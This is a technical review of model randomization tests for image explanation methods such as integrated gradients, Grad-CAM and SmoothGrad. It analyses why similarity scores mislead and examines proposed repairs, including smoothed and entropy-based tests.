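This is the earlier formula for a digit on an empty background, with the fraction of the image that is black replacing the fraction the digit covers. When both maps are zero in the same 10% of pixels, the formula already gives 0.27. It gives 0.86 at $p=0.5$, which agrees with the simulation, and 0.98 at $p=0.8$.

The value of 0.98 applies to integrated gradients on MNIST, where nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image are black, the same as the baseline. If the scores inside the digit have a rank correlation of $c$, the numerator of the formula becomes $3p+c(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.8$, increasing $c$ from 0 (no agreement inside the digit) to 1 (perfect agreement) raises the score only from 0.984 to 1, so a researcher learns almost nothing about the digit from a score of 0.99.

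Areas that are empty in both maps also raise SSIM and HOG similarity. If 60 per cent of the SSIM windows are empty in both maps, those windows alone contribute about 0.6 to the SSIM of two unrelated maps. HOG similarity rises because cells that are empty in both maps put zeros in the same places in the two lists. Grad-CAM maps also contain many zeros, but the positions of these zeros depend partly on the weights. They raise the correlation only to the extent that they coincide more often than chance would predict.

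Sundararajan and Taly's remedy is to calculate the rank correlation only over pixels that differ between the image and the baseline, which are the non-black pixels if the baseline is black. They tested this on 50 random MNIST images by cascading randomization of a small convolutional network. The absolute correlation stayed high over all pixels, but over the non-black pixels it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at around 0.4.

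### The image as a common factor

The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, and the map is the image times a random vector. Sundararajan and Taly tested this by multiplying each image by two independent random vectors and comparing the products. The mean absolute rank correlation over the non-black pixels was 0.424, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The curve for the randomized network settled at about the same value.

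The reason for this floor is that a bright pixel tends to get a high magnitude in both products, and a dark pixel a low one. Its height depends on how much the brightness varies. The logarithm turns each product into a sum, $\ln|x_iu_i|=\ln|x_i|+\ln|u_i|$, in which only the first term is common to both maps. If $V$ is the variance of $\ln|x_i|$ over the non-black pixels and the random vectors are Gaussian, the correlation of the logarithms is

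$$r=\frac{V}{V+\pi^2/8}\approx\frac{V}{V+1.23}$$

Rank correlation should be close to this, since logarithms preserve the order of the pixels. If every non-black pixel had the same brightness, the floor would be zero. A floor of 0.424 corresponds to a $V$ of about 0.9, so pixels typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of 2.6. The floor will therefore differ for photographs, other baselines and other pixel scalings. Calculating it for a new dataset takes only a few lines of code, because it requires the images but no network.

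The floor and the shared zeros together explain the original result. With $p=0.8$ and $c=0.424$, the rank correlation over the whole image is 0.99. According to Sundararajan and Taly, the MNIST curve in the workshop paper was nearly 1.0, so random numbers in place of gradients would have produced almost the same score.

Keeping the signs brings the expected rank correlation between unrelated maps to zero. Assuming the random gradients are positive and negative equally often, a bright pixel in a signed map gets a large positive score about as often as a large negative one, so its average rank is in the middle, as is a dark pixel's. Brightness therefore doesn't predict whether a pixel will rank high or low. This agrees with Sundararajan and Taly's measurement, in which the signed rank correlation over all pixels fell to 0.0.

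Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that the same multiplier appears in gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a method that averages gradients over random baselines. The floor is therefore a problem for all of these methods.

#### Artefact of the score or defect of the map?

In their full paper, Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied a photograph by two random vectors and compared the products on all of their measures as they increased the noise. The photograph dominated the products even when the random vectors changed drastically. They give no figures but conclude that methods close to gradient times input could "conceivably mostly return the input" where the gradients look noisy.

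Both groups of researchers therefore agree that the image produces the high score, but they interpret it differently. Sundararajan and Taly consider the high correlation an artefact of dropping the signs and counting pixels that are zero by construction. Adebayo and colleagues consider it a property of the method, since a map that is mostly the photograph gives a user little information about the network.

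Each conclusion is right for a different question. Testing whether the scores depend on the weights at all requires removing the image's contribution, and 0.424 is the correct starting point for that on MNIST. But someone who looks at an absolute map on a screen also sees the image's contribution. For that user, a reference value of 0.98 is a warning about the map, and subtracting it from the score would hide the problem.

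Sundararajan and Taly's note covers only integrated gradients and only MNIST, though they expect the same issues elsewhere. They argue that the workshop paper had not shown explanation methods to be untrustworthy, and they state that their note does not show the methods to be trustworthy. Signed drawings of the maps looked different to them after randomization, with parts of a digit 8 switching from positive to negative, but they leave open how viewers would interpret the change.

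A reference value should correct for shared features that the user knows about and accepts, such as a black background or a coarse grid, but not for the invariance that the test is meant to detect. Correcting for everything that two maps have in common would make any method look acceptable. For example, guided backpropagation partly recovers the photograph even in a network with random weights, so its maps from two different random networks are very similar. If a researcher used that similarity as the reference value, the method's score in the randomization test would look ordinary, even though the high reference value is itself the evidence against the method.

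A randomized network is the right reference for claims that a finding reveals something a trained network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this comparison across many explanation techniques. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports similar false findings in a language model with random weights, and warns that the harder cases are effects large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network. Cao and Wu's boxes, drawn from ResNet-50 activations, are such a case, because an untrained network located objects nearly as well as a trained one.

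### Smooth maps and chance correlations

Shared zeros and a shared image raise the average score of unrelated maps. Smoothness leaves the average at zero but spreads individual scores much more widely around it. The correlation between two unrelated maps with $N$ independent pixels has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A map for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels, which would give 0.003 if they were all independent. But a Grad-CAM map for this network is enlarged from an 8 × 8 grid, so it has at most 64 independent values, and the standard deviation is about 0.13.

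Correlations of 0.2 or −0.2 between unrelated Grad-CAM maps are therefore unremarkable. Shuffling the pixels to estimate what chance can produce would give a threshold of about 0.007 at the 5 per cent level. If the true spread is 0.13, about 96 per cent of unrelated pairs would exceed that threshold in either direction and count as significantly similar or dissimilar. The real spread may be wider, because neighbouring grid cells respond to overlapping parts of the photograph and so are not independent.

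Averaging over images only partly solves this problem. If the chance deviations were independent, the mean over 50 images would vary by only about 0.02. But all 50 comparisons use the same two networks, and a random network's maps may highlight the same corner of the grid for every photograph. The deviations then add up instead of cancelling, which is a reason to repeat the randomization with several sets of random weights.

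#### How brain researchers construct reference maps

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they correlate brain maps, such as maps of task activity and receptor density. Nearby points on the cortex tend to have similar values (spatial autocorrelation), partly for biological reasons and partly because the analysis smooths the images. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that the variance of a chance correlation is $1/N$ only if the maps are white noise. Autocorrelation lowers the effective number of observations below $N$, which widens the range of chance correlations.

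*Null map performance*, part of the documentation for the brain-mapping program NiSpace, reports that realistically smooth maps have roughly 10 effective degrees of freedom, whether they have 70 regions or 400. Plain shuffling then gives false positives in 60 to 70 per cent of tests, instead of the nominal 5 per cent. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* notes that ordinary p values depend on a rather arbitrary choice between a few large regions and thousands of small ones. P values for enlarged Grad-CAM maps have the same problem, because the number of pixels is just as arbitrary.

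The solution is to compare the observed correlation with those of surrogate maps, artificial maps that keep the smoothness of the original but have no relation to the other map. Researchers have several ways to make them:

- The spin test projects the map onto a sphere, rotates it at random and projects it back. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* compares observed Spearman correlations with those for 10,000 rotated versions of one of the maps.
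- BrainSMASH generates random maps and matches their variogram, a curve of how much values differ at each distance, to that of the original.
- Fourier phase randomization, long established for time series, splits a signal into waves, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts it by a random amount.
- Eigenstrapping, which Koussis and colleagues introduce, extends this idea to the folded surface of the brain. It splits a map into patterns from coarse to fine and mixes patterns of similar fineness by random rotation.

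Koussis and colleagues cite tests in which two surrogate methods, the spin test and BrainSMASH, still produced two to ten times as many false positives as they should on very smooth maps. The spin test's rotations can also move regions without data into the map.

#### Adapting surrogates to explanation maps

Explanation maps lie on a rectangular grid, so the counterpart of the spin test is simply to shift one map by a random distance and let the part that leaves on one side re-enter on the other. For Grad-CAM, it makes sense to do this on the 8 × 8 grid before enlarging it. That grid allows only 63 nonzero shifts, so the smallest possible p value is 1/64, and a map that is strong at one edge and weak at the opposite one gets an artificial step where the edges meet. Fourier phase randomization also works directly on a rectangular grid and offers far more surrogates. However, it sums many independently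 shifted waves, so the surrogate values tend towards a Gaussian distribution, whatever the original distribution was. Grad-CAM maps consist largely of zeros and a few strong areas, so they would need the step that Koussis and colleagues describe as optional, which restores the original values.

*Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) arranges the columns of a data table on a plane so that an image network can process them, then tests whether columns with high explanation scores lie close together. It uses Moran's I, a spatial statistic that averages the product of neighbouring scores' deviations from the mean and divides by the variance. It estimates the chance level by shuffling the scores over the fixed positions. Plain shuffling is correct there because the question is whether the map has any clustering at all. When two maps are compared, both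 are usually known to be clustered, and shuffling would destroy the clustering that the reference maps need to keep.

For methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, products of the image with random vectors are a better reference than surrogates that match only the map's smoothness. Integrated gradients maps of the same digit are all zero in its black background, which makes them more similar. A shifted or phase-randomized map no longer has its zeros there, so it would score near zero against the original and make any real pair look very similar by comparison.

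Photographs also tend to show their subject in the middle, so two Grad-CAM maps may agree there for any pair of networks that respond to objects. Random shifts remove this central bias from the reference maps. Comparing the trained network's map for one photograph with the randomized network's map for another preserves it and takes little computation. These pairs have the same resolution and typical layout as the real ones, but their two photographs differ in content.

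### Scaling the maps before measuring

Maps from different methods and networks can differ in scale by orders of magnitude, so researchers scale them before comparing them. The choice of scaling matters most for SSIM and mean squared error. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its largest absolute score, but Binder and colleagues object that this value is unstable.

Their first argument is that the maximum does not settle down as the number of pixels grows. For scores drawn from a normal distribution, the largest magnitude among 784 pixels lies about 3.4 standard deviations from zero on average, and among 89,401 pixels about 4.5. The same kind of map therefore becomes fainter after scaling if it has more pixels. Binder and colleagues also cite a formula for the variance of an estimated quantile, the value below which a fraction $p$ of the scores lies. In its usual form it is

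$$\sigma^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f(x_p)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $f(x_p)$ the density of scores at the quantile. (They print the density without the square.) Few scores lie near the extremes, so the density there is low and the variance high. For normally distributed scores, the estimate of the 99.9th percentile has about 56 times the variance of the estimate of the median.

The consequences are worse for real explanation maps, because they have a few extreme pixels. Take two maps of 224 × 224 pixels that are identical except for one pixel, which has a score of 10 in the first map and 50 in the second. The other scores have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each map by its maximum reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 in the first map and 0.02 in the second. A window without the differing pixel and with a mean of zero then gets an SSIM of 0.54, although its scores were the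 same in both maps before scaling.

Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the square root of its second moment:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{A_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j^2}}$$

This sets the average squared score to 1. The odd pixel is now only one of 50,176 terms in the sum, and the two divisors differ by about 2 per cent instead of a factor of five. They prefer the second moment, which measures distance from zero, to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the mean. Their reason is that a score of zero means that a pixel contributed nothing, while the mean of a map has no such interpretation.

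This scaling also gives mean squared error a known reference value. If $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ are two scaled maps, the average of $(\tilde A-\tilde B)^2$ is 2 minus twice the average of $\tilde A\tilde B$. For unrelated zero-mean signed maps, the expected product is zero, so the expected error is 2. For the absolute values of unrelated Gaussian scores, the expected error is 0.73 because both maps have a positive mean. Two absolute maps with an error of 0.73 can therefore be unrelated, while the same error between zero-mean signed maps would mean a correlation of 0.64.

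For SSIM, a researcher also has to choose and report the data range used in its constants, because scaling maps by their second moment doesn't give them a fixed maximum.

No scaling rule preserves the sum of the integrated gradients scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that this sum approached zero on MNIST as they randomized more layers, because the network no longer gave the original class a high score. Scaling hides this change, so a comparison of integrated gradients maps should report both maps' sums with the similarity score.

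## Why a low score may only show noise

If the maps of a trained and a randomized network score no higher for similarity than unrelated maps, randomization may have destroyed the explanation, or both maps may have been mostly noise from the start, since two samples of noise do not match either. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise gets close to the best possible result in a model randomization test. They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether a method responds to randomization at all, but not to rank the methods that do.

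### The proofs for SSIM, rank correlation and squared error

The proof for SSIM concerns one window of two maps $A$ and $B$, which come from the original and the randomized network. The SSIM of the window is the factor $l$, which compares the means, times a fraction with the numerator $C_2+2\sigma_{AB}$. Hold the means and variances fixed and assume that the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero or positive. The covariance occurs only in that numerator, which is smallest when $\sigma_{AB}=0$. The factor $l$ can't exceed 1 in magnitude, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is never larger than $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. The smallest possible magnitude of SSIM is therefore at most

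$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

An explanation method that ignored the image and output new random numbers for each network would reach this minimum. It would rank above every method whose maps stayed partly similar after randomization, even though its maps explain nothing. A fixed random pattern would get an SSIM of 1 because it would be identical for both networks.

The theorem as stated fixes only the means, but the proof also needs fixed variances, since a map with stronger contrast would lower the bound further. The proof also replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, and the two generally differ. This matters little for independent noise that is symmetric around zero, because positive and negative covariances are equally likely and cancel. Signed maps often have windows with negative covariance, which can bring SSIM to zero or below. Noise then no longer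 gives the lowest score, but its score is still very small, as Binder and colleagues point out.

The proof for Spearman rank correlation is shorter. The numerator is the covariance of the two maps' ranks, so if that covariance can't be negative, the correlation is lowest when the covariance is zero. Binder and colleagues add that the ranks have non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do, but this is not always true. For the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6), the covariance is positive because of the last pixel, but the rank correlation is −0.14. Explanation maps often have a few extreme pixels like this, so the proof has to assume non-negative covariance for the ranks themselves.

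A higher mean squared error means a larger change. When maps are scaled by their second moment, the expected error between them is 2 minus twice the expected product of the two maps' scores. With fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected error is therefore highest when the covariance is zero. For the gradient and integrated gradients, Binder and colleagues found errors close to 2, the value for unrelated maps with means near zero. They regard this as a possible sign of noise, but the same value would be expected if randomization had destroyed a clear explanation, and the error alone can't distinguish the two cases.

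The proof does not cover HOG similarity. It would need a separate assumption, because non-negative covariance between the pixels does not imply non-negative correlation between the histograms. The conclusion probably still holds in practice, because HOG similarity between gradient maps and Gaussian noise was about zero in the 2018 calibration, and block normalization amplifies faint noise.

### How much noise lowers the score

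The proofs matter in practice because gradient maps contain a lot of noise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within small regions of the input space and jumps at the boundaries between them. Binder and colleagues cite David Balduzzi and others, whose work on "shattered gradients" describes the gradients of such networks as statistically similar to noise. Binder and colleagues expect the same of gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which average over several inputs.

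A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let each map be the sum of a pattern and independent noise, and let the noise have $r$ times the variance of the pattern. If the patterns of the two networks have a correlation of $c$, the correlation between the maps is

$$\rho=\frac{c}{1+r}$$

With $r=4$, two maps from a noisy method correlate at only 0.2 even when their underlying pattern is the same. A noise-free method would get the same score only if randomizing the weights reduced the correlation between its patterns from 1 to 0.2. The two methods would appear equally sensitive to the weights in a ranking by similarity, even though randomization did not change the noisy method's pattern.

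Running the method twice on the same network does not reveal this kind of noise. The gradient is an exact calculation, so the second map is identical to the first. But a researcher can add a change to the image that is too small to see, and compare the two maps of the same network. In the model above, their correlation is $1/(1+r)$, which is the highest score that the method could get after randomization. Charles Spearman described the corresponding correction in his 1904 paper on correlation. If $A'$ and $B'$ are the maps for the slightly altered image, an estimate of the correlation between the patterns is

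$$c\approx\frac{\rho(A,B)}{\sqrt{\rho(A,A')\,\rho(B,B')}}$$

Suppose the score after randomization is 0.2. If a tiny change to the image lowers the correlation to 0.25 in both networks, the corrected value is 0.8, and most of the pattern survived. With a correlation of 0.95 instead, the corrected value is 0.21, and most of the pattern is gone. The formula is exact only for Pearson correlation under this model, but it shows that measuring the effect of a tiny image change in each network would distinguish these two cases.

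Experiments sometimes provide a similar ceiling without being designed to. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes a ten-layer set of weights with Quantus, a software library for testing explanations, and compares the maps by Spearman correlation. Randomizing the layers cumulatively from the output down gave scores between −0.24 and 0.28, while randomizing only the fourth layer gave 0.92. The maps can therefore stay similar when the network changes, so noise is unlikely to explain the low scores.

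Noise in this sense is not necessarily an error in the map. The gradient correctly gives the rate of change of the class score at one point, even if the rate is quite different at a neighbouring point. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the fluctuations reflect features of the learned model or only the limits of the method. If they come from the model, a new network should have different fluctuations and a low score is correct, but the score still does not show that the map contained anything a person could use.

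The problem also puts methods that reduce noise at a disadvantage. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the cascade on a network that recognizes crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. SmoothGrad maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 after the classifier was randomized and 0.81 after the last block of features was randomized too, while Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 and 0.37. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but SmoothGrad averages gradient maps, which removes noise that would have lowered its score. The raw gradient, which the comparison leaves out, might have scored far lower and seemed to pass the test, although it contains the same pattern.

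### Blurring the highest-ranked regions gives a different order

Binder and colleagues began with a disagreement between randomization tests, which alter the model, and faithfulness tests, which alter the image. They compared them on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using three trained networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

For the faithfulness test, they made a blurred copy of each image. They found the 30 square regions with the highest average score in the map, replaced them one after another with the same regions of the blurred copy, and recorded the softmax score of the class. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image looks less artificial than one with grey or random patches. The 30 regions cover about 13 per cent of a 224 × 224 image if each is 15 × 15 pixels, and about 4 per cent if each is 8 × 8 pixels. They also ran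 cascading randomization from the output down and measured SSIM.

The two tests gave nearly opposite results on all three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse on the randomization test, because their SSIM after randomization was higher than that of the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But in the blurring test, they lowered the class score substantially more than those three methods.

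Noise in the gradient maps explains part of this gap. It lowers their SSIM and also makes them worse at finding the regions that matter. Binder and colleagues attribute the rest to structure that randomizing the upper layers leaves in place. They warn in the published version of the paper that tuning an explanation method's settings to do well in a randomization test may make the method noisier.

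The blurring test is also biased, because blurring changes a patch full of edges far more than a patch of clear sky. Guided backpropagation closely resembles an edge detector, so it will tend to select the patches that blurring changes most. It could therefore do well without any information about what the network used. An edge detector in the same comparison would have shown how much of the advantage comes from this bias, but Binder and colleagues did not include one.

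Another difference between the two tests is that SSIM compares detail within small windows, while the blurring test uses only the average over each region. In a signed gradient map, positive and negative scores within a region cancel, so a region with strong scores of both signs gets a low average. Part of the gap may come from this averaging rather than from a difference in faithfulness.

Everyone who wrote the paper except Leander Weber also helped introduce LRP in 2015, Sebastian Lapuschkin under his earlier name, Sebastian Bach. This is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the comparison of methods, but it doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check in a few lines.

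### Faithfulness tests depend on how the pixels are removed

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness tests are imperfect, because the altered image is partly implausible and different alterations give different results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) had measured how large this problem can be in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a convolutional network to 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. On all 10,000 test images, they compared gradient magnitudes, gradient times input, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector that does not use the network.

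Their main measure was the area over the perturbation curve. Let $f(x^{(k)})$ be the class probability after $k$ pixels have been replaced. The measure is the average drop over $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the mean over all images. If the highest-ranked pixels go first, a good map should give a large value. If the lowest-ranked pixels go first, it should give a small one.

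When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour of the dataset, gradient times input did best. When they used random colours, SHAP did best. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was among the two best. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, but it can beat actual explanation methods under this order because it gives its lowest scores to large areas of uniform colour, where replacing a few pixels removes little information that the network uses.

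They also used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, to test whether the methods rank the same from image to image. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had a more stable rank than the real methods. With random colours instead of the average colour, it was 0.13. The ranking on one image is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another.

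Different measures of faithfulness also agreed poorly. Scores for removing the highest-ranked pixels first and scores for removing the lowest-ranked first were positively correlated across images, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.77 depending on the method. A high score is good on one measure and bad on the other, so a positive correlation means that maps that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Both scores probably reflect mainly how easily the network loses confidence in a given image. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, and do not claim that their figures apply elsewhere.

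Other work confirms that the method of removal affects the result. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a study of aerial and satellite images, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of a field with a black rectangle, and the model's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. A faithfulness test would count the covered part of the field as evidence against the class.

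Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways of replacing pixels or other features in images, sound and brain recordings: with zeros, with values interpolated from the neighbourhood, and with values from an adversarial copy of the input, altered slightly to increase the network's error. In all six kinds of data, the "most faithful" method was different with the adversarial copy than with zeros or interpolation. For images, it was Grad-CAM with zeros and interpolation, and a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM with the adversarial copy.

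Random maps were used to check each kind of replacement for bias, since with a random map it should make no difference whether the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features are replaced first. The adversarial copy was generally the least biased by this check, but it may have another bias. The alteration follows the gradient of the network's error, so replacing one feature raises the error, to a first approximation, in proportion to the size of the gradient there. A map of gradient magnitudes should therefore do well by construction. The gradient or a version of SmoothGrad ranked as the most faithful method in all five kinds of sound and brain data.

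Given these results, the blurring test cannot establish that guided backpropagation and LRP are better than gradient methods. The disagreement does show that a ranking by SSIM after randomization needs other evidence to support it.

### Averaging the maps before comparing them

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model randomization test, both now in Quantus. One of them, the smoothed test, reduces noise before the comparison. For each network, it averages the maps from $N$ noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and then compares the two averages. This works with any explanation method. If the noise in the maps is independent from copy to copy, averaging divides its variance by $N$, and the correlation in the earlier model becomes $c/(1+r/N)$. With $r=4$ and $N=50$, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.93 for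 maps with identical patterns, and from 0.10 to 0.46 for maps whose patterns correlate at 0.5. The expected score stays at zero if the patterns are unrelated, so a large rise is evidence that noise had hidden a similarity.

Hedström and colleagues used SSIM to test seven explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, randomizing the layers from the input upwards. Fifty copies were enough, since the results changed little between 50 and 300 copies. As expected from the argument about noise, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ variant of LRP barely changed.

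But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise accounts for roughly a tenth of that difference. The rest must have other causes, unless the averaging left much of the noise in place.

Part of the rise may also come from the averaging itself. For two of the methods, SmoothGrad and the gradient's absolute value (which they call Saliency), Hedström and colleagues use maps without signs. Signed noise averages towards zero, but the absolute values of noise average towards the same positive number at every pixel. The two maps being compared then become nearly flat, and SSIM gives flat maps with equal means a high score. For absolute maps of independent Gaussian noise, scaled by their second moment, the expected SSIM of two unrelated maps rises from about 0.005 to 0.14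 when each is an average of 50 maps and the data range is 2. With a data range of 10, it rises from 0.11 to 0.80. This effect can't explain why maps from the plain gradient, which kept its signs in the experiment, also became more similar.

The amount of noise is hard to reproduce from the description. SmoothGrad usually sets the noise's standard deviation by multiplying a fraction such as 0.2 by the range of pixel values, but Hedström and colleagues print 0.2 divided by the range. For a range of 4, the first rule gives a standard deviation of 0.8 and the second gives 0.05.

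They themselves raise the more basic objection that noisiness is arguably a property of the explanation method. A doctor who uses a gradient map sees the noisy map, not the average of fifty. The smoothed test measures whether the method has a stable pattern that depends on the weights, while the original test measures whether the displayed map changes. The smoothed test also takes a lot of computation, especially for methods that already average. SmoothGrad used 20 copies in this study, so the test needs 1,000 gradient maps per image for every state of the network.

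### Replacing similarity with entropy

The other repair, which its authors call the efficient test, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(E_{S'}(x))-\xi(E_S(x))}{\xi(E_S(x))},\qquad \xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i$$

The test computes the entropy $\xi$ by sorting a map's pixel scores into $B$ bins and taking $p_i$ as the share of pixels in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues use 100 bins. Entropy is zero if all pixels fall into one bin and highest, at $\ln B$, if they are spread evenly across the bins. A positive $q$ means the map became more complex, and Hedström and colleagues treat a higher $q$ as a sign of greater faithfulness.

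For example, suppose the maps have eight pixels and the scores are sorted into four bins. In the trained network's map, six pixels have scores near zero and two stand out, so the bin counts are 6, 1, 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0.74. In the random network's map, the counts are 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The result is $q=(1.39-0.74)/0.74=0.88$.

The test needs only two maps per image, instead of one for every step of the cascade, which is why *REPEAT* (2024) adopted it to evaluate uncertainty maps. A method that returns random numbers does not score well, because its maps have the same entropy for both networks and $q$ is about zero.

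However, entropy ignores where the scores are. If the random network's map contained the same scores in shuffled positions, rank correlation would be about zero and $q$ would be exactly zero, so $q$ would treat a complete change in what the map highlights as no change. Reversing the sign of every score also leaves the entropy unchanged, because it only reverses the order of the bins. Hedström and colleagues nevertheless mention as an advantage that the calculation keeps the signs.

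#### Does a random network give a more complex map?

The test assumes that the complexity of a map follows the complexity of the network's output. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output has higher entropy, since its probabilities are spread over many classes, and that its explanations should therefore contain less information. But the entropy of a random network's output depends on the size of its weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large constant makes the network almost certain of one class, so its output entropy falls to nearly zero. The gradient of the class score is only multiplied by the same constant, so its histogram keeps its shape and the map's complexity stays the same even though the output's entropy has fallen.

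The score for Grad-CAM can move in the wrong direction. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero, and with random weights the combined map may be negative everywhere. The final map is then blank and has zero entropy, so $q$ is −1, the worst possible score, even though the map changed completely.

Guided backpropagation could score well on this test merely by reproducing its input. In a trained VGG-16 it suppresses some of the background, while in a random one it reproduces the photograph. If that adds grey levels to areas that were nearly uniform, the entropy rises and the method scores better. In the experiments guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 verdict, though nobody has shown that this rise in entropy is the cause.

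Extreme pixels are also a problem, because a histogram usually divides the range from the lowest to the highest score into equal bins. This makes it independent of scale but sensitive to the extremes. For a 224 × 224 map of Gaussian noise, 100 bins give an entropy of about 3.9. If one pixel has a score of 50 standard deviations, the bins become more than six times as wide and the entropy drops to about 2.0. If only the trained network's map had such a pixel, $q$ would be about 0.9 even if all the other scores in the two maps had the same distribution. The same instability led Binder and colleagues to stop dividing maps by their maximum.

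Hedström and colleagues compared ten explanation methods and random maps on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. After randomization, none reached the entropy of a fully random map, so the researchers concluded that all of them perform poorly in absolute terms. That standard is too strict, because their random maps have evenly distributed scores, which give the highest possible entropy of 4.6. Even a map of pure Gaussian noise would fall short, since it reaches only 3.9.

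Random maps ranked lower under the entropy test than under the original test, as intended, but they were not always last. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins. The formula gives random maps a score of about zero, so any method whose entropy falls after randomization ranks below them.

### How reliable are the repaired tests?

Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing evaluation measures, to compare the original test with the two repairs. MetaQuantus makes small and disruptive changes to the images and, separately, to the network's weights. A reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a small change, but different scores and a different ranking after a disruptive one. A test's reliability score is the mean of four numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how well it meets these expectations.

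They ran this on two small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 for ImageNet, using four sets of explanation methods for each network. The first two rows of the table give results for one set (gradient magnitudes, LRP with the $z^+$ rule, and gradient times input). The last two rows are averages calculated from their published figures.

| Setting | Entropy test | Smoothed test | Original test |
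|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one set of methods | 0.740 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| ImageNet with VGG-16, same set | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.650 |
| Mean of the eight MNIST and Fashion MNIST settings | 0.668 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| Mean of the eight ImageNet settings | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.623 |

The entropy test came first in nine of the 16 settings, the smoothed test in seven and the original test in none. But the entropy test's advantage comes almost entirely from the small images. On ImageNet it is no more reliable than the original test, and the differences there are mostly smaller than the standard deviations of around 0.05. The count also depends on the source used for one ResNet-18 setting, where the main table gives the entropy test 0.709 and the original 0.691, but a supplementary figure gives 0.700 and 0.705.

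A mean of four numbers can also hide a serious weakness. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which introduced MetaQuantus, reports an overall score of 0.660 for one randomization test on Fashion MNIST. The test scored 1.000 for giving different results after disruptive changes, but only 0.062 for giving stable results after small ones. A reliable test can also be invalid, since one that consistently measured the photograph's brightness would do well on stability without measuring anything about the explanation.

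The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Weber and Lapuschkin co-wrote both the criticism of the original test and the repairs to it, and Hedström, Lapuschkin and Höhne also co-wrote the MetaQuantus paper. Independent checks are scarce. The closest is a study by Klotz and colleagues, which has no authors in common with these papers but comes from the same Berlin institutions. They applied MetaQuantus to ten evaluation measures on three datasets of aerial and satellite images and found randomization and robustness measures more stable than measures of faithfulness, localization or complexity. This supports the use of randomization tests in general, but a stable test can still favour noisy maps. *REPEAT* uses the entropy test as a tool and does not evaluate the test itself.

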